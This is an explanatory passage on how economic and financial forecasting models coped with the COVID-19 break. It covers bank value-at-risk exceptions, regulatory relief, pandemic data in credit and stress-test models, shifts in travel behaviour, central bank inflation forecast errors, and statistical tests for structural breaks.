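Banks measure the risk in their trading portfolios with value-at-risk (VaR), the loss they should exceed on only a small share of days, such as 1 in 100. In the simplest method, historical simulation, the bank calculates what today's portfolio would have gained or lost on each of the last 250 trading days and uses one of the largest losses as its VaR.

In this example, value at risk (VaR) is the third-largest loss. An invented portfolio's three largest losses in a calm year are €1.6 million, €1.4 million and €1.2 million, so its VaR is €1.2 million. Markets then crash for six days.

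| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR at the start | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Loss | 2.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

The loss exceeds VaR on all six days because the estimate is still based mostly on a year of calm days and lags behind the new losses. From day 7, VaR is too high. Even if no later loss exceeds €1.2 million, VaR stays at €5 million until the €7 million loss drops out of the 250-day window about a year later. VaR then falls back to €1.2 million overnight, although nothing has happened in the market that day.

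A backtesting exception is a day on which a bank's loss exceeds its VaR. If VaR is set so that this should happen on 1 trading day in 100, a bank should have about 0.6 exceptions in a quarter. Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021), in *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, counted 57 at nine of the largest US banks in the first quarter of 2020, an average of 6.3 each. Losses on those days totalled $6.3 billion, and the largest share came from corporate credit.

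The banks' trading desks nevertheless made money in March 2020, because profits from new trades during the day more than covered heavy losses on their existing portfolios. Those profits do not make the banks' VaR estimates more accurate. The models were only meant to forecast losses on the existing portfolio, and backtesting assumes that a bank keeps the previous day's portfolio unchanged.

### Regulators set the exceptions aside

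US capital rules multiply both VaR and a second VaR, calculated from a period of severe stress, by a factor that depends on the number of exceptions in the last 250 trading days. The factor is 3 for up to four exceptions, 3.5 for six, and 4 for ten or more. Without the stressed VaR, the invented portfolio would need capital of 3 × 1.2 = €3.6 million before the crash and 3.5 × 5 = €17.5 million after it. Most of the increase comes from the higher VaR, and the penalty for exceptions adds €2.5 million.

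Regulators feared that banks would cut back their lending and trading if capital requirements jumped while they were losing money. US regulators froze each bank's factor at its end-2019 level until September 2020, which reduced requirements by about $3.3 billion, or 9%. They later excluded all exceptions from 6 to 27 March 2020. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority temporarily let firms offset the effect of new exceptions, according to *PRA statements on approach to VAR back-testing exceptions* (Vester and Lovegrove, 2020).

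The US relief removed the exceptions from the count but left the March 2020 price movements in the data used to estimate VaR. For the stressed part of the requirement, banks must also use the period that would have been worst for their portfolio. Before 2020 this was almost always the 2008 crisis, but banks whose portfolios would have lost more in March 2020 must now use that period instead.

Setting the exceptions aside is fair if even a good model would have had them. Abboud and colleagues tested this on an equal mix of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. Their best benchmark was a GARCH model, which updates its estimate of volatility every day:

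variance(t) = ω + α·error(t−1)² + β·variance(t−1)

| Model | Exceptions, first quarter of 2020 |
|---|---|
| GARCH, coefficients updated daily | 6 |
| GARCH, coefficients from 2019 | 9 |
| Historical simulation | 9 |
| GARCH, coefficients from 2019 and data a week old | 11 |
| Nine large banks, own portfolios (average) | 6.3 |

Abboud and colleagues blame the market rather than the models, because the banks did about as well as the best benchmark despite having much more complicated portfolios. But they also note that banks tend to set VaR cautiously high, which would have limited their exceptions even if the models reacted slowly.

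Other evidence suggests that some models did adjust slowly. *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023) examined individual trading desks and found that exceptions in the previous ten business days predicted further ones, and did so more strongly during the pandemic. In a good model, past exceptions should not predict new ones, because VaR would already have risen. Both findings can be right, since a shock can cause exceptions in every model on the first day but only in slow ones over the next two weeks. Regulators treated fast and slow models alike by excluding every exception in the period. They could instead have excluded only as many as a good benchmark model would have produced.

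Abboud and colleagues suggest that volatility had started to behave differently, because the estimate of α rose from 0.29 to 0.39 during March. The standard errors of the two estimates are 0.07 and 0.11, so the rise could easily be chance. A practical drawback of the refitted model is that a bank using it would have forecast high volatility for much of the following year. Each day, the effect of a shock on the variance is multiplied by α + β, which rose from 0.873 to 0.996. The time for half the effect to disappear therefore rose from about five trading days to well over a hundred.

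Newer international rules, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, base capital requirements only on a period of stress, so the requirements should jump less when markets move sharply. The rules still penalise exceptions, though supervisors may waive the penalty. *FRTB Special report 2020* (2020) described backtesting as a remaining problem.

### Pandemic data in the next generation of models

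European supervisors are most concerned about models that make loans look safer than before. Large banks can use their own default models to calculate capital requirements, but must base them on a long-run average default rate that includes a representative mix of good and bad years. If a bank's average default rate over ten years is 3% and it adds two pandemic years at 2%, the average falls to 2.8%, which lowers its capital requirement.

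In June 2022, the European Banking Authority (EBA) published four principles on the use of COVID-affected data in banks' internal ratings-based (IRB) models. One of them, in *Principles on representativeness of COVID-19 impacted IRB relevant data* (2022), deals specifically with risk estimates that have dropped significantly since the end of 2019. According to Advisense's *EBA's principle for COVID impacted data for IRB models* (2022), a bank that wants to lower its long-run average default rate has to show that support measures did not directly or indirectly cause the fall in defaults. That is hard to prove when almost every borrower had some form of help, so banks are likely to keep using the old averages.

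The Federal Reserve runs its own models to test whether large banks could survive a severe recession. In *Proposed Model Changes for 2026 Stress Test* (2025), it treats the pandemic in three different ways:

- **Credit cards: a separate slope.** The 2025 model used no data from 2020 onwards. The proposed one uses data up to June 2023 and gives changes in unemployment a separate effect during the pandemic, like the last row of the invented lender's table. Without this term, the Federal Reserve says, the model would lose much of its sensitivity to unemployment.
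- **Mortgages: exclusion.** The time between a default and the sale of the home comes from loans liquidated between 2005 and 2019. Bans on foreclosure made this time unusually long during the pandemic, and the Federal Reserve thinks a repeat is unlikely.
- **Company loans: a different predictor.** Unemployment and GDP often had unstable or implausible effects when the sample included the pandemic. The proposed model relies mainly on the BBB spread, the extra interest that medium-quality companies pay to borrow, and keeps the pandemic data.

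The first two choices affect predicted losses in opposite directions. The separate slope keeps predicted card losses high in a recession, whereas leaving out the long mortgage delays lowers the predicted loss on each default, so excluding data is not always the cautious choice. The third choice leaves part of the problem to the scenario designers, who have to decide how far spreads would widen, which depends partly on whether the government would step in.

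These were still proposals in 2026. That year's test used the 2025 models with only limited changes, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Methodology* (2026), and in June the Federal Reserve (2026) was still reviewing comments on the rest.

Excluding pandemic data from a model can preserve a valid relation or hide a real change, depending partly on what the model is for. A stress test is used to check whether a bank would survive without a rescue, so it makes sense to estimate defaults without government support. Provisions should reflect the losses a bank expects, including some chance that the government would help again. If a lender's default rate at 10% unemployment is 5% without support and 2% with it, the stress test would use 5%. If there is a 50% chance of support, provisions would use the expected rate of 3.5%.

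Including the pandemic years as ordinary data gave an estimate of 3.2%, the same as if the lender had assumed about a 60% chance of government support. That probability came from the number of pandemic years in the sample and how high unemployment was in them, not from the lender's judgement. It would fall as ordinary years were added, even if governments had become more willing to intervene.

Excluding the pandemic years also assumes that the earlier relation was stable. In the car-loan data that relation had already weakened before the pandemic, so a bank that ends its sample in 2019 still has to decide how much weight to give the years before 2008. Using more than twenty years of car-loan data, Canals-Cerda (2026) argues in *Model Risk Under CECL* for models that banks can adapt quickly to new shocks. Re-estimating Fritsch and Prescott's car-loan model with data up to June 2020 removed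 about two-thirds of its forecast error for the two pandemic years, but unemployment hardly mattered in the re-estimated model.

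## Which changes lasted after the recovery

Leaving the pandemic years out of a model makes sense only if the old patterns returned afterwards. For the US business cycle they largely did, and Stock and Watson date the end of the unusual behaviour to late 2022. But they also list changes that may have lasted, including more remote work, an increase in new businesses, and a workforce reduced by deaths, early retirement and long COVID.

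A series can settle at a new level and still respond to shocks as it used to. In a first-order autoregression, the long-run average m can change while φ, which determines how fast the series returns to that average, stays the same. For example, a railway might average 100 passengers a month before the pandemic and 80 after it, with φ at 0.8 in both periods. A strike that reduces ridership by 10 in one month would leave a shortfall of 8 the next month and 6.4 the month after, in either period. But if a forecaster keeps using the old average of 100, one-month-ahead forecasts will be 4 passengers too high on average.

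Stock and Watson's method would also tend to miss a lasting change in level, because they converted nearly all their series to monthly growth rates. If a series falls by 20% in April 2020 and stays at the lower level, its growth rate is −20% in that month and normal in every later one. A test on growth rates from 2023 and 2024 would not detect the drop. That would be a problem for someone deciding how many trains to run, though not for someone forecasting growth.

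### What remote work does to a transport forecast

Transport planners often forecast trips by multiplying the number of jobs by the number of trips per worker in a travel survey. If habits change after the survey, the forecast can fail even when every economic input is right. Suppose a 2019 survey found that a city's 100,000 office workers all commuted by train five days a week. The jobs forecast turns out to be correct, but the workers now come in three days a week. The table gives journeys to work in thousands.

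| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the 2019 survey | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| Three days, spread evenly | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 300 |
| Three days, mostly midweek | 30 | 90 | 90 | 70 | 20 | 300 |

The weekly forecast is 67% too high in both cases. But in the last row, the railway still needs nearly as many trains on Tuesdays as before, while four-fifths of its former Friday passengers no longer travel that day. Lowering every day's forecast by 40% would leave Tuesday's trains badly overcrowded.

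The weekday pattern is fairly easy to re-estimate because a year of daily data contains about 52 Tuesdays. A new holiday pattern takes much longer to estimate because each year has only one August. These changes need not alter how commuting responds to a recession. If a tenth of jobs disappear, the number of journeys falls by a tenth in every row.

### Longer stays, mostly from a small group

Remote work may also have changed how long people stay away from home. In *Slomads Rising* ("slomads" are remote workers who travel slowly), Katz and Savage (2025) analysed US bookings on the rental platform Airbnb, where they both work. They included every booking made from January 2019 to December 2024 except stays of more than 180 nights.

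| Date of booking | Average nights | Median nights | Stays of 28 nights or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 – February 2020 | 3.68 | 2 | 1.43% |
| March 2020 – June 2021 | 4.36 | 3 | 2.72% |
| July 2021 – December 2024 | 4.07 | 3 | 2.04% |

Somewhat more than half of the rise in the average remained after mid-2021, so forecasting either a full return to normal or a permanent shift to the pandemic level would have been inaccurate.

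Stays of a month or more averaged about 55–60 nights in all three periods. Assuming 57 nights each, they contributed about 0.82 nights to the overall average before the pandemic and 1.16 nights after mid-2021. That difference accounts for most of the 0.39-night increase in that average. The average of all the shorter stays rose only from about 2.9 nights to 3.0. The median rose from two nights to three, but because stays are counted in whole nights, it can jump by a full night when the share of one- and two-night stays falls from just over half to just under half.

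Katz and Savage added indicators for the three periods to a seasonal ARIMA model of the monthly average length of stay. The indicators improved the fit significantly (p = 0.015), and Katz and Savage took this as evidence of a structural level shift. But they tested the indicators jointly, so the jump in March 2020 could have produced the result by itself. A direct test would compare the first period with the last. The average stayed near 4.1 nights for three and a half years, which is better evidence that the change lasted. However, the study has only fourteen months of earlier data, too few to tell whether stays were already lengthening. The bookings also do not record why guests stayed, so the link to remote work is plausible but unproven.

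### Booking lead times: a gradual shift in shares

Travel companies also need to know how far ahead customers book, because most of their revenue arrives only when the trip takes place. *Lead Times in Flux* (2025) compared the full distribution of Airbnb lead times in US cities with that of 2018. For domestic travel to San Francisco in 2020, the average lead time rose by only about 3%, which hid a shift from mid-length lead times towards very short and very long ones. Austin's and Miami's patterns returned towards those of 2018 fairly quickly, while Boston's and San Francisco's stayed different, so a single national correction would not have suited either pair.

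Shares are awkward to forecast because they must stay positive and add up to 100%. Katz (2026), in *Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention*, solves this by modelling the logarithms of ratios between shares, which always convert back into valid shares. A break then adds one term to the model's average:

shift(t) = Δ · w(t) · v

The direction v records which shares gain and which lose. The size Δ is how far they eventually move. The timing comes from w(t), which rises along an S-shaped curve from 0 in the last month before the break towards 1:

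w(t) = [S(t) − S(0)] / [1 − S(0)], with S(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−κ(t − τ)))

Here t counts months from the last ordinary one, τ sets when the curve is steepest and κ how fast it rises. Suppose 30% of customers book in the month of travel, 40% one or two months ahead, and 30% earlier. A complete shift doubles the first share and halves the third, before the model rescales them to add up to 100%. With τ = 2 and κ = 1, the shares change like this:

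| Months after the last ordinary one | w | Same month | 1–2 months | Earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.43 | 39% | 39% | 22% |
| 4 | 0.86 | 49% | 36% | 15% |
| 6 | 0.98 | 52% | 35% | 13% |

An ordinary dummy variable for the period after the break would put the full shift into the first month.

Katz tested the model on Airbnb's monthly lead times, divided into ten categories, in four world regions. The data ran from January 2014 to January 2021, and the forecasts began in July 2020. The table compares the model with a gradual shift to one with an immediate shift and one that didn't account for the break.

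| | No break | Immediate shift | Gradual shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error per share, 1 month ahead (points) | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Outcomes inside the 80% interval, 1 month ahead | 54% | 66% | 80% |
| Average error per share, 6 months ahead (points) | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Outcomes inside the 80% interval, 6 months ahead | 44% | 56% | 75% |

Modelling the break clearly improved the forecasts. The main advantage of treating it as gradual was that the forecast intervals were about the right width. Treating it as an immediate shift gave smaller errors six months ahead, probably because the transition was mostly over by then, but there were only eight forecasts at that range.

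A more flexible model, in which Katz let each share depend on the past values of every other share, did much worse. It had 144 more coefficients, its one-month error was 2.9 points instead of 1.7, and its 80% intervals contained only 45% of outcomes. Less than a year of data after the break was too little to estimate so many coefficients.

The function w can only rise, so the model assumes that the change will last and cannot be used to test whether it does. This limitation matters in Katz's second application, where the share of stays of 28 nights or more spiked in mid-2020 and later fell part of the way back. For stay lengths in three regions, the model with an immediate shift had an average one-month error of 0.7 points, against 0.8 for the model with a gradual shift, and both produced reasonable intervals. In simulations where four-fifths of the shift later reversed, the gradual model's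 80% intervals contained the true average shares 73% of the time, compared with 79% when nothing reversed.

Very slow changes were hard to date. In another set of simulations, the estimated timing of these changes (κ = 0.1) was off by about three to four months on average, because the middle of such a slow curve looks like an ordinary trend. A company whose customers gradually start booking later over several years may never be able to tell when the break happened.

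### Inflation broke a year later than output

Central banks made their largest errors on output in 2020 and their largest on inflation from mid-2021. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, a review by the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, gives the Bank's typical errors one year ahead, in percentage points:

| | 2015–19 | Early 2020 to early 2021 | Mid-2021 to autumn 2023 |
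|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.64 | 1.02 | 4.60 |
| GDP growth | 0.85 | 12.95 | 3.75 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.55 | 0.84 | 1.55 |

Excluding only 2020 from the data would have removed the worst of the GDP errors but almost none of the inflation errors. Part of the unemployment error arose because the Bank's February 2021 forecast assumed, by convention, that the government would not renew its furlough scheme. Most people expected it to, and the renewal came shortly afterwards.

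Other forecasters made inflation errors similar to the Bank of England's. Typical errors at the five other central banks with comparable forecasts ranged from 3.1 percentage points in Canada to 5.0 in Sweden and the euro area. The average outside forecast for Britain missed by 4.67 points, and its errors were almost perfectly correlated with the Bank's. The Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) found that an autoregression, a VAR, the Bank's own theory-based model and a survey of forecasters would not have beaten its published forecasts over the past decade. Coroneo (2025), in *Forecasting for monetary policy*, also judged the Bank's inflation forecasts accurate relative to common benchmarks, despite their large errors. Using a different standard model would therefore probably not have prevented those errors.

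### Separating the pandemic from energy and war

In August 2021 the Bank of England expected inflation to peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and then fall back to its 2% target. Inflation reached 10.8% in the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast for that quarter. Bank staff later re-ran the forecast with the actual paths of energy and other prices to find out how much each had contributed to the error. The last row of the table shows the part of the error that these prices do not explain.

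| Source of the error | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Energy prices | about 4 |
| Global export prices, with their usual effect | nearly 1 |
| Additional effect of global export prices | about 2 |
| Everything else, on balance | about 1 |

The first two rows show errors in the inputs, which can make a forecast wrong even if the model describes the economy correctly. The Bank takes energy prices from financial markets, and the gas price it assumed in August 2021 was 77% below the actual price a year later. The third row shows a change in a relation, though possibly a temporary one, because British prices reacted faster and more strongly to foreign costs than they normally do. This figure is the least certain, since staff inferred it from the components of inflation instead of calculating it with the model.

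Dividing the error between the pandemic and the war is harder. The Bank links the energy shock largely to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but it also reports that gas prices had already risen by more than 600% in the year to January 2022. Export prices rose because of supply-chain disruption, strong demand for goods as economies reopened, and higher energy costs. The roughly 3 points from export prices are therefore the closest figure in the table to a pandemic share, but they include some energy costs. The division also depends on how the pandemic shock is dated. *The Nature of the Inflationary Surprise in Europe and the USA* (Bejarano Carbó, 2024) limits the "Covid shock period" to the first half of 2020, before inflation had begun to rise.

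Euro-area studies give similar figures. Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2022), in *What explains recent errors in the inflation projections*, attributed about three-quarters of the errors in 2021 and early 2022 to wrong assumptions about inputs, especially energy prices. A later ECB analysis found that this share fell during 2022 and cited other shocks, such as the reopening of the economy. Angelini, Darracq Paries and Zimic (2025), in *The 2021-24 inflation surge through the lens of the ECB-BASE model*, examined projections that were 8 points too low by the end of 2022 and attributed about 70% of the error to energy and food prices combined. Energy contributed the most in 2022, and food became more important in 2023.

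### Did the change in inflation last?

Short-term euro-area projections regained their accuracy. In *An updated assessment of short-term inflation projections by Eurosystem and ECB staff*, Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2023) reported that accuracy got worse after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and began to improve in the last quarter of 2022. A year later, in *An update on the accuracy of recent Eurosystem/ECB staff projections*, Chahad, Martínez Hernández and colleagues (2024) found that errors were close to their pre-pandemic size.

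In Britain the evidence is more mixed. One-year forecasts improved after 2022, but inflation kept exceeding the two- and three-year forecasts, and wages grew faster than expected. The Bank of England concedes that energy and other external shocks cannot fully explain this. It suggests that workers obtained higher pay to make up for higher prices, which raised firms' costs, and that there may also have been a longer-lasting change in how firms and workers set prices and wages. It is too early to tell whether that lasting change occurred, because when the Bank published its evaluation, the latest three-year forecast it could check dated from August 2022, when energy prices were still extreme.

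*Inflation Persistence in Europe* measured how slowly inflation shocks fade and found a clear increase in persistence as its researchers added newer data. Its full-sample estimates still implied that the effects of the pandemic and the war would be long-lasting but temporary. Because the study appeared in 2022, it is more a forecast of the recovery than evidence about it.

A temporary rise in inflation permanently raises the price level unless prices later fall or grow unusually slowly. Two years of 8% inflation instead of 2% leave prices about 12% higher. A model of inflation may need only an indicator variable for those two years, but a model of rents or wages in pounds needs a permanent upward shift.

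### When the measurement changes

An apparent break in the data can also come from how statisticians collect them. Britain's Office for National Statistics suspended its usual Labour Force Survey estimates in autumn 2023 because too few people were responding. Bernanke therefore had no survey figure for unemployment after the second quarter of that year and used the Bank of England's internal estimate for the third quarter.

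Low survey response can bias estimates as well as make them less precise. Suppose 5% of the workforce is unemployed and half of everyone answers the survey. Later, only 20% of employed people and 25% of unemployed people answer. Measured unemployment rises to 6.2%, although nobody has lost a job. The sample is also about 60% smaller, which makes the random error more than 50% larger. Statistical offices give more weight to groups that respond less, such as young people, but this removes the bias only if the people who answer resemble those in their group who don't.

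A forecasting model cannot distinguish a change like this from a real level shift. Payroll and tax records, which do not rely on survey responses, can help to tell them apart. A model can also appear to have failed only after the statistics office revises earlier figures. The Bank of England's recent forecasts of GDP and the labour market, for example, are closer to the first published figures than to later ones. Seasonal distortion left over from 2020 can also wrongly suggest that a model has failed.

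### Testing for a lasting break with few observations

A standard break test searches the whole history for the date with the strongest evidence of a break. Because it tries so many dates, the evidence at any one of them has to be stronger. A shift in the average typically has to be about three standard errors from zero to count as a break, compared with two if the analyst names the date in advance. Hall, Tavlas and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the detection of structural breaks* that such tests have very little power to detect a break at the end of the sample, where policymakers need them. They propose using the knowledge that a major shock has just occurred and repeating the test as each new observation arrives.

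Their simulations suggest that this would have identified a break in inflation by the end of 2020, while the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank were still calling the rise temporary in 2021. Inflation began its sustained rise only in 2021, so an alarm at the end of 2020 could have warned policymakers that their models were unreliable, but it could not have predicted that gas prices would multiply. Repeated testing also needs a stricter threshold, because twelve independent tests at the 5% level have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm. That chance is lower when the tests use overlapping data, but still well above 5%.

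Quarterly inflation rates show a change in inflation sooner than annual rates do. If prices rise by 0.5% a quarter and then by 2% in the latest quarter, the annual rate goes from 2.0% to 3.5%, because it still includes three calm quarters, while the latest quarter expressed as an annual rate jumps to 8.2%. In *Forecasting in turbulent times*, Giannellis, Hall and colleagues fitted the same kind of autoregression to both measures for the euro area and Britain, and the quarterly version picked up the 2021 rise sooner. It also followed inflation much better than the central banks' forecasts did, but that comparison is unfair because the autoregression looked one quarter ahead and the central banks four, and because its coefficients came from data that included the surge. Quarterly rates are also noisier, so a forecaster who relies on them will react to more one-off price changes.

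Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026) show in *Could the Bank of England have avoided mis-forecasting UK inflation during 2021–24?* that a run of large and growing forecast errors in the same direction can be used to estimate how a trend has changed. They accept that unpredictable shocks caused some of the Bank's failures but argue that it also reacted late. Bernanke had a related concern that the Bank's habits of building each forecast from the last one with small adjustments, and of correcting models by judgement, may hide a change in the economy.

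A run of forecast errors with the same sign is strong evidence of a lasting change only if the forecasts are one step ahead. If positive and negative errors are equally likely and independent, the probability that six in a row have the same sign is about 3%. Two-year forecasts made every quarter are not independent, because each shares seven of its eight quarters with the next, so one large surprise can produce a long run of misses in the same direction. The Bank's repeated two- and three-year errors are therefore weaker evidence of a lasting change than the same number of independent errors would be.

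It also matters which model produces the errors. Perron and Yamamoto (2018) recommend estimating the coefficients once, on the earlier data, and keeping them fixed during the test. If the analyst keeps refitting the model, it gradually adjusts to the new level, and its errors shrink when they should be adding to the evidence of a break.

With a fixed model, a forecaster can test the level and the response separately. If the true average has moved from m to m* and the true coefficient from φ to φ*, the old model's error is

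error(t) = (1 − φ*)(m* − m) + (φ* − φ)(y(t−1) − m) + ordinary noise

Regressing the errors on a constant and on last month's gap from the old average estimates the change in level (the constant) and the change in response (the slope). In the railway example, the constant would be about −4 and the slope about zero, meaning that only the level changed. The regression should use data from after the disruption ended, so that a few extreme months do not determine the estimates.

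The amount of data needed to detect a shift depends on the shift's size. If ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the shift adds 0.5 to each of them, a forecaster needs about 31 observations for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level. That takes about two and a half years with monthly data and nearly eight years with quarterly data. With φ at 0.8, an added error of 0.5 corresponds to a level shift of 2.5, so quite large shifts in slow-moving series can go undetected for years.

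A change in how quickly a series recovers from a disturbance is even harder to detect. If the series stays close to its new level, last month's gap from the old average is nearly constant, and the regression cannot separate a change in recovery speed from a change in the average. Only another large movement would show whether the series still recovers at the old speed. Testing many series together, as Stock and Watson did, can reveal a widespread change sooner, but it provides little information about any one series.

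Forecasters often have to publish before they know when the new pattern began. Altansukh and Osborn (2021), in *Using structural break inference for forecasting time series*, propose averaging forecasts over the plausible break dates instead of choosing one. A rail company that cannot tell whether commuting settled down in July 2021 or a year later could fit its model to the data from each date onward and average the two forecasts. The exact date hardly matters if the forecasts are close, but if they differ widely, the company should plan for a wider range of passenger numbers than either model gives.
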